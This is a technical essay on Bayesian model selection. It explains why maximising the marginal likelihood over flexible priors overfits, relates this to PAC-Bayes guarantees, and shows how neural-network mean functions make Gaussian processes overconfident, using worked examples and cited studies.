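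$$p(D\mid h)=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w\mid h)\,dw\;\le\;p(D\mid\hat w)\int p(w\mid h)\,dw\;=\;p(D\mid\hat w).$$

The inequality replaces every likelihood under the integral with the largest one, and the final step holds because the prior integrates to one. The marginal likelihood is an average of likelihoods, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The two sides are equal only when the prior puts all its probability on values of $w$ that maximize the likelihood. If $\hat w$ is the only such value, that prior is a point mass at $\hat w$.

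Llorente, Martino and colleagues (2022) give this proof in *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection*, and also prove that a point mass on the worst-fitting value gives the lowest possible marginal likelihood. An analyst can therefore get any marginal likelihood between these two extremes from the same likelihood function by choosing the prior. They call the upper extreme "maximum overfitting" because a point mass on the best fit carries no penalty for complexity.

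If the prior can be any distribution over $w$, type-II maximum likelihood picks the point mass at $\hat w$. The posterior is then the same point mass, because values with zero prior probability also have zero posterior probability. The predictions are therefore those of ordinary maximum likelihood, with $w=\hat w$ and the same tendency to fit noise.

Most families of priors contain only densities with some width. If the centre can move and the width can shrink, the marginal likelihood still rises towards $p(D\mid\hat w)$ as the prior concentrates on $\hat w$, provided the likelihood is continuous there. If the noise variance is also a hyperparameter and some $w$ gives a curve through every data point, the marginal likelihood can have no upper bound. The likelihood of that curve grows without limit as the noise variance goes to zero, and the marginal likelihood of a prior concentrated on that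 curve grows with it.

Lotfi and colleagues observe that the likelihood of one model can always serve as the marginal likelihood of another. Suppose an analyst puts an ordinary prior on a regression weight $w$ and averages over it. If the analyst instead makes the prior a point mass at a new hyperparameter $\mu$ and maximises the marginal likelihood over $\mu$, then $\mu$ is the old weight under a new name, now fitted by maximum likelihood.

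The KL form of the log marginal likelihood (the posterior's fit to the data minus its KL divergence from the prior) gives the same answer. When the prior is a point mass at $\hat w$, the posterior equals the prior, so the KL term is zero and the fit term is the maximum log-likelihood. Both terms then have their best possible values. With an ordinary prior, this can happen only if the data leave the prior unchanged.

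*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) calls the two terms of this decomposition accuracy and complexity, and concludes that maximising the marginal likelihood gives models that are "maximally accurate, but also minimally complex". Complexity here means the distance from the prior to the posterior, so when the prior is free, a model that has memorised its training data also fits this description. The distance is small when the data add little to the prior, and equally small when the prior was copied from the data.

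Variational bounds, which replace the posterior in the KL form with an approximate distribution $q$, have the same problem. Lotfi and colleagues point out that concentrating the prior on an overfitted solution and setting $q$ equal to that prior makes the KL term zero. The bound may favour such a prior more strongly than the exact marginal likelihood does. It normally lies below the exact value, but $q$ can easily match a point mass, so the gap disappears where overfitting is worst.

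This matters in practice because people use these bounds to fit very large numbers of hyperparameters. A variational autoencoder encodes each data point as a few hidden variables and reconstructs it with a neural network called the decoder. The decoder's weights, often millions of them, all count as hyperparameters, although sharing them across all the data points makes them harder to fit to the noise in any one point.

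### Ten observations with a free prior mean

In the ten-observation example, let the prior on the unknown mean $u$ be normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, and treat both as hyperparameters. Up to the same constant as before, the log marginal likelihood is

$$\log p(D\mid\mu,s^2)=-\tfrac12\log(1+10s^2)-\frac{10\,(0.5-\mu)^2}{2(1+10s^2)} .$$

The prior mean appears only in the second term, and setting $\mu=0.5$ makes that term zero for every value of $s^2$. The remaining term, $-\tfrac12\log(1+10s^2)$, is highest at $s^2=0$.

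The optimum is therefore a prior with mean 0.5 and variance 0. The log marginal likelihood rises from −0.96, the best value with the prior centred on zero, to 0, which is the log-likelihood at $u=0.5$ and therefore the highest possible value. When $\mu$ was fixed at zero, the best $s^2$ was above zero because some width made an average of 0.5 more probable. With $\mu$ at 0.5, widening the prior no longer helps.

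In the table, $\mu$ stays at 0.5 while the prior narrows step by step. The fourth column gives the number of observations that would produce the same posterior variance under a flat prior. The last column shows how often a nominal 95% interval would contain the true $u$ over many samples of ten, if the analyst set the prior mean to the sample average each time.

| Prior variance $s^2$ | Log marginal likelihood | Posterior standard deviation of $u$ | Equivalent number of observations | Actual coverage of 95% interval |
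|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.45 | 0.32 | 10 | 95% |
| 0.15 | −0.46 | 0.24 | 16.7 | 87% |
| 0.1 | −0.35 | 0.22 | 20 | 83% |
| 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 110 | 45% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | unlimited | 0% |

Each step down the table raises the marginal likelihood and makes the error bars worse. A flat prior gives $u$ a posterior standard deviation of 0.32, which is the correct uncertainty for the average of ten observations with variance 1. The prior with the highest marginal likelihood gives a posterior standard deviation of zero.

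The score also drops on new data, on average. Averaged over samples, the log-likelihood at the sample average is exactly one unit higher on the ten observations used to compute that average than on ten fresh ones, as the rule of thumb of one unit per hyperparameter predicts for $\mu$. The variance adds nothing to the gap because it is at the edge of its range.

The damage to predictions is small here because there is one parameter and ten observations. The loss is how far the average log probability of a new observation falls below what the true distribution would give. It is 0.050 with the point mass and 0.048 with a flat prior. The difference grows when there are more parameters per observation. If each of the ten observations had its own unknown mean, and the analyst could place a separate prior on each, the losses for a new observation from one of those distributions would be 0.50 with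 point masses and 0.35 with flat priors.

Estimates of exactly zero also occur in less extreme problems. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) fits a single normal prior, with unknown mean and variance, to the effects in several groups. It warns that plain maximisation of the marginal likelihood can give a variance of zero, which would mean that every group has exactly the same true effect, and adds a mild penalty to prevent this. With eight groups, a noise variance of 1 and a true variance between groups of 0.5, the unpenalised estimate is zero in about 38% of samples.

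### Is the winning prior favoured by Occam's razor?

Someone could accept all of this and still defend the point mass, on the grounds that it is a very simple model. The argument would go:

- A model is simple if its prior spreads probability over few possible data sets.
- A prior concentrated on the best fit spreads its probability over very few data sets.
- When two models both account for the data, the simpler one deserves more belief.
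- The model with the concentrated prior therefore deserves more belief than a model with a broader prior.

The Occam factor's definition of simplicity is acceptable, and a model with a prior concentrated on the best fit meets it. Lotfi and colleagues concede that such a model is "simple", since it can generate essentially nothing except the data set at hand.

The argument for believing the simpler model assumes that both models were proposed before the data arrived. In the dice example from the Edinburgh notes, the ten-sided die and the million-sided die were both specified before the roll. Suppose instead that someone rolls a million-sided die, gets 271,828, and then proposes that the die had 271,828 on every face. This hypothesis gives the result a probability of 1, compared with one in a million for a normal die. But there are a million such hypotheses, one for each number, and this one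 was chosen only because of the roll.

The correct calculation assigns each die a probability before the roll. Suppose the normal die gets half of the prior probability and the million dice with a repeated number split the other half equally, so the 271,828 die gets half a millionth. After the roll, the 271,828 die has a weight of half a millionth times 1, and the normal die has a weight of one half times one millionth. These are equal, so the roll has not changed the odds between a normal die and a die with one repeated number. A second roll would leave little doubt about which kind it is.

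MacKay knew about this problem. *Bayesian Interpolation* mentions a hypothesis that the physicist E. T. Jaynes called the "Sure Thing", which states that the data will be exactly the data that occurred. Its marginal likelihood is huge, but its posterior probability is negligible because it belongs to an immense class of similar hypotheses, each of which should have a tiny prior probability. MacKay adds that comparing models by marginal likelihood alone is like estimating parameters by maximum likelihood. The paper then sets the matter aside because people rarely propose such models seriously. That was reasonable for a researcher comparing a few kinds of curve, but an optimiser adjusting a flexible prior can arrive at something close to the Sure Thing without anybody proposing it.

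The winning prior is simple, even though the search that found it was complex. The log marginal likelihood includes a term for how far the posterior is from the prior, but none for how much the prior was adjusted to fit the data.

### What it costs to select a prior

We can work out the missing term with PAC-Bayes (PAC means "probably approximately correct"), a branch of learning theory. A PAC-Bayes bound is a guarantee about expected loss on new data. It depends on the training loss and on the KL divergence from the posterior to a prior fixed before seeing the data.

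When MacKay, in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, plotted marginal likelihood against test error for a set of small neural networks, the two agreed well, but the paper notes that no theoretical connection between them had yet been established. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, provided one. They take the loss on a data point to be minus its log-likelihood, and assume that the $n$ data points are independent draws from one distribution. They also assume that the loss is "sub-gamma", which means roughly that very large losses are rare enough, with $s^2$ and $c<1$ measuring how rare. (This $s^2$ is not the prior variance of the ten-observation example.) Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training data,

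$$\text{expected test loss of a draw from the posterior}\;\le\;\frac{s^2}{2(1-c)}-\frac1n\log\big(p(D\mid h)\,\delta\big).$$

The marginal likelihood appears in the bound because the total training loss, averaged over the posterior, plus the KL divergence is exactly $-\log p(D\mid h)$, which is the KL form with the signs reversed. For a given prior, the bound improves as the marginal likelihood rises. Mlodozeniec, Reisser and Louizos (2023), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Through Neural Network Partitioning*, list this among the reasons to choose hyperparameters by marginal likelihood.

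The proof shows why that reason requires a fixed prior. For a single value of $w$ chosen without looking at the data, the training loss is an unbiased estimate of the test loss, so the gap between them is unlikely to be large. More precisely, $\exp\big(n\,(\text{test loss}-\text{training loss})\big)$ has a bounded average over possible data sets. If the prior is fixed, this average stays bounded when we also average over the prior, because the order of the two averages does not matter. Markov's inequality, which says that a positive quantity rarely exceeds its average by a large factor, then gives a bound on the prior average that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. A further inequality extends the result from the prior to any posterior, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence between them.

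If the prior depends on the data, we can no longer swap the averages, because the prior may be concentrated on values of $w$ whose training loss is, by luck, far below their test loss. The theorem therefore holds for every posterior at once, however it was chosen, but only for a single prior that does not depend on the data.

An analyst can account for choosing among several priors by writing down $k$ of them before seeing the data and applying the theorem to each with $\delta/k$ in place of $\delta$. The chance that any of the $k$ guarantees fails is then at most $\delta$, so the analyst may pick the prior with the highest marginal likelihood. Replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/k$ adds $\log k$ to $-\log p(D\mid h)$, which Lotfi and colleagues describe as equivalent to adding $\log k$ to the KL divergence.

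Germain and colleagues get the same penalty by treating the choice of prior as another unknown. If all $k$ candidates start out equally probable, putting all the probability on one gives a KL divergence of exactly $\log k$. Averaging over the candidates instead of choosing one gives a tighter bound, because it replaces the highest marginal likelihood divided by $k$ with the mean of all $k$ marginal likelihoods, which is at least as large.

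The penalty for choosing from a short list of models is trivial. In one experiment, Germain and colleagues drew 15 noisy points from a sine curve and fitted polynomials of degree 1 to 7, all with the same fixed prior variance on the coefficients. The marginal likelihood was highest at degree 3, and the loss on 1,000 new points tended to rise for degrees above 4. The penalty for choosing among these seven models is $\log 7$, or 1.9 nats (a nat is one unit of natural-log probability).

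By comparison, Lotfi and colleagues used a neural network as the mean function of a Gaussian process with 50 training points. The network has one input and two hidden layers of 50 units each, so it has $100+2{,}550+51=2{,}701$ weights and biases, all of them hyperparameters. The table treats each choice as a selection from a finite list and divides the penalty for it by the 50 observations.

| What the analyst chooses | Number of candidates | Cost in nats | Cost per observation |
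|---|---|---|---|
| A polynomial degree from 1 to 7 | 7 | 1.9 | 0.04 |
| Three hyperparameters, ten values each | 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.14 |
| 2,701 weights at 1 bit each | $2^{2701}$ | about 1,900 | 37 |
| 2,701 weights at 8 bits each | $2^{21608}$ | about 15,000 | 300 |

At 300 nats per observation, the bound guarantees nothing, though the network could still predict well. The count is also pessimistic, because a great many weight settings describe nearly the same function, and counting those together could reduce it. But it would be very hard to reduce 15,000 nats enough to get a useful guarantee from 50 observations.

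Lotfi and colleagues go further and argue that tuning real-valued hyperparameters with a gradient method removes any guarantee, because it searches an uncountably infinite set of models. This reads the theorem correctly, but it doesn't distinguish three continuous hyperparameters from three thousand. The marginal likelihood usually changes smoothly with a length-scale or a noise variance, so an analyst could round each one to a grid fixed in advance, lose very little marginal likelihood, and recover a guarantee with a penalty of a few nats. The number of hyperparameters matters much more than whether they are continuous.

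For the ten observations, moving the prior mean raised the log marginal likelihood by 0.96. The penalty for choosing among just three priors is $\log 3=1.10$, which exceeds that gain even if we don't penalize the earlier tuning of $s^2$.

The bounds also contain a term, $s^2/(2(1-c))$, that does not shrink as data accumulate. In the linear regression with 20 inputs that Germain and colleagues used to compare bounds, it left a permanent gap of about 0.14 between the bound and the true loss. The guarantee also concerns single draws from the posterior, whereas a Bayesian normally averages the predictions of many draws. Averaging can only lower the log loss, so the guarantee still holds, but it does not reflect how much averaging helps. Lotfi and colleagues make a similar criticism of the marginal likelihood itself. If a neural network's posterior has several separate peaks that fit equally well,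 a prior that allows only one of them need not score any lower, although averaging over all of them would often predict better.

### Whether to widen the search

The marginal likelihood and held-out data can rank models differently, as MacKay found with the neural networks in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*. The networks used weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero and is equivalent to a normal prior on them. Marginal likelihood and test error agreed closely when the prior suited the problem, but much less closely when all the weights had to share one decay rate.

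In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, MacKay (1992) concluded that a poor match between marginal likelihood and test error helps to reveal bad assumptions in a model. He then looked for new model structures with a higher marginal likelihood, and giving different layers their own prior variances improved both the marginal likelihood and the test error. In *Bayesian Interpolation*, he likewise treats each prior as a hypothesis about the world, so a researcher who gets awful predictions has learned something and may return to the same data with new priors.

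Lotfi and colleagues agree that a mismatch is a reason to re-examine the assumptions, but object that this advice "could easily lead to overfitting". They also doubt that a good model must have a high marginal likelihood. A researcher might deliberately choose a broad prior over solutions that the data can quickly tell apart, and such a model would predict well despite its low marginal likelihood.

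The case for MacKay is stronger than this exchange suggests. Giving each layer its own variance adds two or three hyperparameters, which carries a penalty of a few nats. The reason for doing it is that the layers play different roles, which does not depend on the noise in a particular sample. Test error was also part of the procedure, since a disagreement with it prompted the wider search. If the new model's prior had been concentrated on the best fit, the next comparison with held-out data would have exposed the overfitting.

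Some of Lotfi and colleagues' results also fit his account. They compared neural networks of different architectures on image classification, using an approximate marginal likelihood. Without tuning the prior scale, the correlation between marginal likelihood and test accuracy could be negative. It became positive once they tuned a separate prior scale for each layer. They reply that the theory doesn't single out one scale per layer as the right amount of freedom. Among convolutional networks alone, one scale for the whole network gave too little freedom, and they expect that a separate prior mean and variance for every weight would give too much.

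That reply is strong, because a researcher cannot tell from the marginal likelihood when to stop searching. The highest value found rarely falls when the search covers more priors, and it never falls if the larger set of priors contains the smaller one. It is also easy now to leave out the test error that was available in 1992. People choose the marginal likelihood partly so that they can train on all the data, and an optimiser that adjusts thousands of hyperparameters in one run makes no comparison with held-out points along the way.

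MacKay's *Bayesian Interpolation* describes a way to penalize the search, which Patrick and Wallace used in 1982 to deal with extremely elaborate theories of how people had laid out ancient stone circles. They based each theory's prior probability on the length of the computer program needed to decode the data under it, so a theory that took longer to write down got a lower prior. For the network above, this method would penalize the length needed to write down the weights, which at 8 bits each is the 15,000 nats in the table.

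MacKay left such penalties out, reasoning that with a large amount of data the Occam factor would always matter more. That holds for a fixed list of models, since the penalty for each one stays the same as evidence accumulates. The argument does not apply when the model has more hyperparameters than data points.

### Using the data twice

Lindley's complaint about type-II maximum likelihood is essentially that it uses the data twice. Polson and colleagues, who agree with him, list several consequences. No joint distribution over hyperparameters, parameters and data allows a prior that depends on the data. Intervals for the parameters are too narrow, by an amount that depends on how precisely the data determine the hyperparameters. The posterior also depends on how the hyperparameters are estimated, so matching moments gives a different posterior from maximising the marginal likelihood, even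 with the same likelihood.

In the ten-observation example, the phrase can be exactly right. A prior with mean 0.5 and variance 0.1 has the same shape as the likelihood, so multiplying them gives a posterior variance of 0.05. Twenty observations would produce the same variance, so each observation has counted twice. With a prior variance of 0.01, each observation counts eleven times.

But using the data at two levels is not a mistake in itself. By the rules of probability,

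$$p(w,h\mid D)=p(w\mid D,h)\;p(h\mid D),$$

and the data appear in both factors. MacKay presents it as an advantage of the Bayesian framework that all the data can inform both the fitting of a model and the comparison between models. What type-II maximum likelihood does wrong is to replace the second factor, a whole distribution over $h$, with a single value.

The example shows what that replacement throws away. Keep $s^2$ at 0.15, and give $\mu$ a flat prior instead of maximising over it. The posterior of $\mu$ is then normal with mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. For any given $\mu$, the posterior of $u$ has variance 0.06 and mean $0.4\mu+0.3$. The total variance of $u$ is therefore

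$$0.06+0.4^2\times0.25=0.06+0.04=0.10,$$

which is the correct variance for the average of ten observations. The data entered at both levels, and each observation counted once. Type-II maximum likelihood keeps the 0.06 and drops the 0.04.

As $s^2$ shrinks, the uncertainty moves from the first term to the second. At $s^2=0$ the first term is zero and the second is the whole 0.10. All the uncertainty about the parameter is then uncertainty about the hyperparameter $\mu$, which the method discards. The marginal likelihood is highest there because it has no term for the uncertainty in $\mu$.

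Wolpert (1992), in *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks*, objected to plugging in a single hyperparameter value. He argued that an exact answer was available in closed form and easier to use, and that the most probable weights found by MacKay's procedure were entirely the product of approximation error. The four-object example, in which the rival method shrank good measurements almost to zero, partly answers this objection by showing that an exact density can still have a misleading peak.

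Polson and colleagues accept Good's defence of the method as a shortcut when many groups each contribute some information about the same prior. With a single group of ten observations, the uncertainty in $\mu$ (a standard deviation of 0.5) is larger than the uncertainty in $u$. They think the defence gets weaker as the prior gets more flexible. When a whole distribution is estimated instead of a few numbers, its uncertainty is harder to carry through to the answer, and the intervals can be too narrow whenever the sample is small compared with the variety of priors allowed.

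## How a neural-network mean function makes a Gaussian process overconfident

Fortuin (2021) points out in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* that virtually any function can serve as the mean of a Gaussian process, so a modeller can use a neural network's output directly. This makes it easy to move the prior onto the data. Kernels are more restricted because they have to produce valid covariance matrices, which most neural networks do not. Fortuin thinks that choosing the network's weights before seeing any data "seems like an impossible task", so people usually learn them by optimising some objective. When that objective is the marginal likelihood, every weight becomes a hyperparameter.

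### Where the mean enters the formula

The mean function affects the log marginal likelihood only through the residuals, $r=y-m(X)$, which appear only in the data-fit term, $-\tfrac12\,r^{\top}K_y^{-1}r$. The log-determinant term, $-\tfrac12\log|K_y|$, is the same whether the mean function has no adjustable weights or thousands. Lotfi and colleagues say that the mean does not appear in the Occam factor.

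The complexity penalty in the KL form of the marginal likelihood even shrinks as the network memorises the data. This penalty is the KL divergence from posterior to prior, which has two parts for a Gaussian process. One measures how much the posterior has narrowed and does not depend on the mean function. The other, $\tfrac12 r^{\top}K_y^{-1}KK_y^{-1}r$, measures how far the predicted mean has moved from the prior mean at the training points, and it goes to zero as the residuals $r$ do.

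### How the variances collapse

If the kernel and noise variance are fixed, maximising the marginal likelihood over the network's weights means minimising $r^{\top}K_y^{-1}r$, a weighted sum of squared residuals. Mora, Yousefpour and colleagues (2024), in *Operator Learning with Gaussian Processes*, note that this becomes the ordinary mean squared error if $K_y$ is the identity matrix. This objective includes no weight decay or other penalty on the network, so a network with enough weights can bring the residuals to zero.

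The weighting in $K_y^{-1}$ does not prevent the network from fitting noise. In the earlier example with two outputs and a correlation of 0.9, the penalty is 19 times as large for residuals of 1 and −1 as for residuals of 1 and 1. For a given reduction in the residuals, the marginal likelihood therefore increases most when the network fits sharp differences between neighbouring points, and noise produces many such differences.

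If $K_y$ stays fixed, fitting the mean function more closely to the data can raise the log marginal likelihood by only a limited amount. When $K_y$ is the true covariance of the residuals, $r^{\top}K_y^{-1}r$ averages $N$, so removing the residuals completely adds about $N/2$, or 25 nats for 50 points.

Now let the signal variance and the noise variance vary too. Write the noise variance as $\lambda\sigma_f^2$, so that $K_y=\sigma_f^2A$, where the matrix $A$ depends only on the length-scale and the ratio $\lambda$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_f^2$ to zero gives

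$$\hat\sigma_f^2=\frac{r^{\top}A^{-1}r}{N}.$$

The best signal variance is proportional to the squared size of the residuals, and with $\lambda$ fixed the noise variance shrinks along with it. Substituting this value back makes the data-fit term exactly $-N/2$, however large or small the residuals are. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) uses the same step in an argument about kernels built on neural networks. The benefit of a closer fit therefore appears entirely in the log-determinant term:

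$$\max_{\sigma_f^2}\,\log p(y\mid X,h)=-\frac N2\log\frac{r^{\top}A^{-1}r}{N}-\tfrac12\log|A|-\frac N2(1+\log2\pi).$$

Each time the network halves every residual, the first term rises by $N\log2$, which is about 35 nats for 50 points. The increase is the same at any length-scale and any ratio of noise to signal, including the limit of zero signal variance, where the model is just a network plus independent noise.

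The table follows this process for 50 points. It starts from a model with a signal standard deviation of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and assumes that the residuals shrink by the same factor everywhere. The last column is the 95% range for a new observation far from the training points.

| Residuals, relative to the start | Best signal standard deviation | Best noise standard deviation | Gain in log marginal likelihood | 95% range far from the data |
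|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | ±1.97 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 34.7 | ±0.98 |
| 1/10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 115 | ±0.20 |
| 1/100 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 230 | ±0.02 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 345 | ±0.002 |

These gains are all far smaller than the missing penalty of about 15,000 nats for choosing the weights of the last section's network.

If the network can pass through every training point, the log marginal likelihood can increase without limit, as in the limiting result from the last section. A minimum noise variance $v$ limits it to $-\tfrac N2\log(2\pi v)$, but it reaches that maximum when the residuals and the signal variance are zero and the noise variance equals $v$. If the network is flexible enough, an optimiser will therefore shrink the error bars to the minimum that $v$ allows.

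Fixing the noise variance at its true value doesn't prevent this overconfidence. The network can still fit the training data exactly, including the noise, and the kernel's signal variance then falls to zero. The model's error bars have the right width for measurement noise but include no uncertainty about the function itself.

### Predictions away from the data

The residuals add a correction to the prior mean. Far from the training points, this correction is close to zero because the kernel value between a new input $x_*$ and every training input is close to zero. If the network fits the training targets exactly, the residuals are zero, so the correction is zero everywhere and the prediction is always the network's output.

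The variance of a new observation is at most $\sigma_f^2+\sigma_n^2$, and it reaches that value far from the data. The optimiser has fitted both quantities to the training residuals, so the widest error bar the model can give depends on how closely the network fits the training points. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) observes that the choice of kernel controls a Gaussian process's uncertainty outside the training region. When the signal variance is learned, a flexible mean function also indirectly controls this uncertainty.

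There is no reason to expect the network to extrapolate accurately. A network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged) is piecewise linear, so with a single input it continues as a straight line beyond its last bend. The error can keep growing along that line while the error bars stay the same width. In the fourth row of the table, the signal standard deviation is 0.01. If the network misses the truth by 1 at one distant point, it is off by 100 standard deviations, which lowers the log probability of that point by about 5,000 nats. The closer fit to all 50 training points had gained 230 nats.

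A zero or constant mean function gives wide bands in the same place because it can remove at most the average of the outputs. The signal variance has to stay large enough to account for the remaining variation. Far from the data, the prediction returns to the constant, with a 95% range of about two signal standard deviations on either side. This range is uninformative, but it usually contains the truth if the function varies there as much as it did in the training region.

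The overconfidence comes from retuning the signal and noise variances on points that the mean function has already fitted. The shape of the mean function doesn't narrow the uncertainty bands by itself. *Leveraging Prior Mean Models for Faster Bayesian Optimization of Particle Accelerators* (Boltz, Martinez et al., 2024) illustrates this with two Gaussian processes that differ only in their mean functions. Away from the data, one prediction returns to zero and the other to a curved mean function, but the predicted variance is the same in both.

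### A demonstration on simulated data

Lotfi and colleagues tested this on 100 evenly spaced points generated from a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel, a length-scale of 0.75 and observation noise of 0.02. They fitted two models to the first 50 points by maximising the marginal likelihood, and used the other 50 to check extrapolation. Both models had a squared exponential kernel, but one had a constant mean and the other had the 2,701-weight ReLU network from the last section as its mean function.

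The constant-mean model extrapolates poorly, but its uncertainty bands widen beyond the training region and look about right. The network-mean model fits the training points closely, but its predictions beyond them are wrong and very confident. We would expect this from the derivation.

Lotfi and colleagues plot one simulated data set and give no test scores for it, so the figure shows that the failure can happen but not how often. The comparison also favours the constant mean, because the data came from a Gaussian process of the same form as that model and had no trend for a network to find. They tested only extrapolation, where predictions depend almost entirely on the prior. A network mean might do much less harm between closely spaced training points, where nearby observations constrain the predictions.

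### A network mean that improved predictions

Lotfi and colleagues give Iwata and Ghahramani's *Improving Output Uncertainty Estimation and Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) as an example of misplaced trust in the marginal likelihood. Iwata and Ghahramani used a neural network as the mean function of a Gaussian process. They expected the network to generalise to regions without data, where a zero-mean process predicts zero, and the Gaussian process to adjust the predictions near the observations. They acknowledged that more flexibility usually means more overfitting, but argued that their method "can help alleviate overfitting" because it averages over the functions. However, it averages only over the Gaussian process's functions and uses a single fitted value for each network weight. They list a Bayesian treatment of the network as future work.

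The experiments used two sets of monthly climate records from 1990, one covering 19 variables at 125 locations in North America and the other covering seven variables at 1,218 US locations. The task was to predict each variable from the others at held-out locations. The experiments compared the combined model with a zero-mean Gaussian process and with the network alone. The table gives the test log-likelihood averaged over the variables, where higher is better.

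| Data set | Training points | Network mean | Zero mean | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 1,081 | 1.52 | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| North America | 657 | 1.39 | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| North America | 271 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| United States | 6,597 | −0.18 | −0.41 | −0.22 |
| United States | 1,358 | −0.20 | −0.37 | −0.28 |
| United States | 609 | −0.27 | −0.41 | −0.37 |

The combined model has the best average in every row. It also has the lowest average squared error in five of the six settings, and in the sixth the network alone is only slightly better (0.317 versus 0.320). These results are evidence that a learned mean function can help.

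The way Iwata and Ghahramani trained their model explains much of the difference from the simulated example. They used a three-layer network with five hidden units. If the three layers include the input and the output, the network has about 100 weights for the first data set, so even the smallest training set had more than two points per weight. The network in the simulated example had 54 weights per point. They also set aside a tenth of the non-test data for validation and used the likelihood on those points, not the marginal likelihood, to decide when to stop training.

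The advantage also shrank with less training data. On the North American records, the network-mean model scored higher than the zero-mean process on all 19 variables with 1,081 training points, on 18 with 657, and on only 10 with 271. One of the nine exceptions at 271 points was the month. The network-mean model predicted it with about a quarter of the zero-mean model's squared error (0.012 against 0.049), but its log-likelihood was much lower (−0.58 against −0.03). Predictions that accurate would have scored about 0.8 with error bars of the right width. Error bars that were too narrow would explain the low score, although bars that were far too wide could also produce these averages.

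### Fixing the mean, the kernel or the form of the trend

The variances collapse when an optimiser fits the mean function and the variances to the same few points. This can happen with a mean function much simpler than a neural network. *Gaussian process surrogate with physical law-corrected prior for multi-coupled PDEs* (2025) uses Gaussian processes to approximate the solutions of differential equations as a physical parameter changes. In one test, the Gaussian processes had solutions at only two parameter values, 0.167 and 0.32, and predicted the solutions at 200 random values between 0 and 0.5. The table shows the relative error with three mean functions, before and after a correction that uses the differential equation.

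| Mean function | Error from the data alone | Error after the physical correction |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.1215 | 0.0563 |
| Average of the training values | 0.1211 | 0.0590 |
| Straight line, fitted jointly with the kernel | 0.4695 | 0.0802 |

A straight line has two coefficients, so it can pass exactly through two points. The paper explains that maximising the likelihood tends to drive the residuals to zero, and the mean function then dominates the predictions. The true relationship did not follow the line, so the error was almost four times as large as with a zero mean. The paper's other experiments used a zero mean.

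Mora and colleagues train neural networks to map one function to another, for instance from the starting state of a fluid to its later motion, and use such a network as the mean of a Gaussian process. They found that estimating the network and the kernel together made the covariance matrices ill-conditioned, meaning that small numerical errors could ruin the calculation, so they fix the kernel's parameters in advance and train only the network. The log-determinant term is then constant, and the matrices need inverting only once. In an example with 400 training pairs from Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the relative error was 7.35% when they trained on the data alone and 1.65% when they also penalised violations of the equation. With the kernel fixed, training can no longer shrink the variances, but the error bars depend on the parameters the analyst chose, and the network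 can still fit noise.

Boltz and colleagues instead keep the network fixed. They tune particle accelerators by Bayesian optimisation, which uses a Gaussian process to choose the next setting to try, and they train the network on simulations or old measurements before tuning begins. Because the network was not trained on the new measurements, their residuals are a fair test of it. If the network is wrong, the residuals will be large, and so will a signal variance fitted to them.

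A neural-network mean worked well when the network's predictions correlated with the real machine. At the ATLAS accelerator at Argonne National Laboratory, a network trained on 3,000 measurements from a nitrogen beam was used to tune an oxygen beam. Over 20 runs, it clearly outperformed a constant mean. In a simulation with 73 adjustable magnets, the search with a network mean reached a better result after one step than the search with a constant mean did after 900.

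A bad mean function can harm the search even when the error bars are accurate, because it still influences which points are tried next. In simulations of the injector at LCLS, an X-ray laser in California, a network whose predictions were slightly negatively correlated with the truth did significantly worse than a constant mean. On the real injector, where the correlation was about 0.29, the network gave a faster start, but the constant mean overtook it after about ten steps. Boltz and colleagues suggest fading the network out as measurements accumulate, and in their simulations this brought the bad network's performance close to that of a constant mean.

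A physical law can also restrict the form of the mean function. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a review, describes how Kobayashi and colleagues grew films of the semiconductor InGaAsP, aiming for a band-gap wavelength within 10 nanometres of 1,180. They modelled the gallium and arsenic content as linear functions of the gas flows and used Gaussian processes to model the deviations from those functions. Their six starting films had wavelengths between 1,120 and 1,163 nanometres. The first new film the method proposed had a wavelength of 1,175 nanometres, which met the target although it was outside the range of the starting data.

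This example and the one with differential equations both used straight lines to extrapolate, but Kobayashi and colleagues had three times as many observations and a physical reason to expect a line. The review recommends such mean functions when the direction or general form of a relationship is more reliable than its exact numbers, and advises checking them against a simpler Gaussian process. It also lists several ways to handle the physical model's parameters, from fixing them in advance to treating them as uncertain. Ziatdinov and colleagues treated them as uncertain and inferred them together with the kernel's parameters, so the predictions included uncertainty about the trend.

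### Averaging over the weights of the mean

When the mean function is linear in its weights, treating them as uncertain has an exact solution. Let $m(X)=Hb$, where $b$ holds $p$ weights and $H$ is the $N\times p$ matrix of feature values at the training inputs. For a straight line, the features are 1 and $x$. Give the weights a normal prior with mean zero and covariance matrix $B$. The outputs are then a sum of independent normal parts, and their covariances add:

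$$y\sim\mathcal N\big(0,\;K_y+HBH^{\top}\big).$$

The result is another Gaussian process, as Iwata and Ghahramani mention, with credit to O'Hagan's work of 1978. The mean function has disappeared, and its flexibility is now part of the kernel. It therefore affects the log-determinant term, which splits into two parts:

$$\log|K_y+HBH^{\top}|=\log|K_y|+\log\big|I+BH^{\top}K_y^{-1}H\big|.$$

The posterior covariance of the weights is $V=(B^{-1}+H^{\top}K_y^{-1}H)^{-1}$, and the second part equals $\log(|B|/|V|)$. Half of it is the logarithm of the weights' prior volume divided by their posterior volume, which is the Occam factor that was missing when the weights were hyperparameters.

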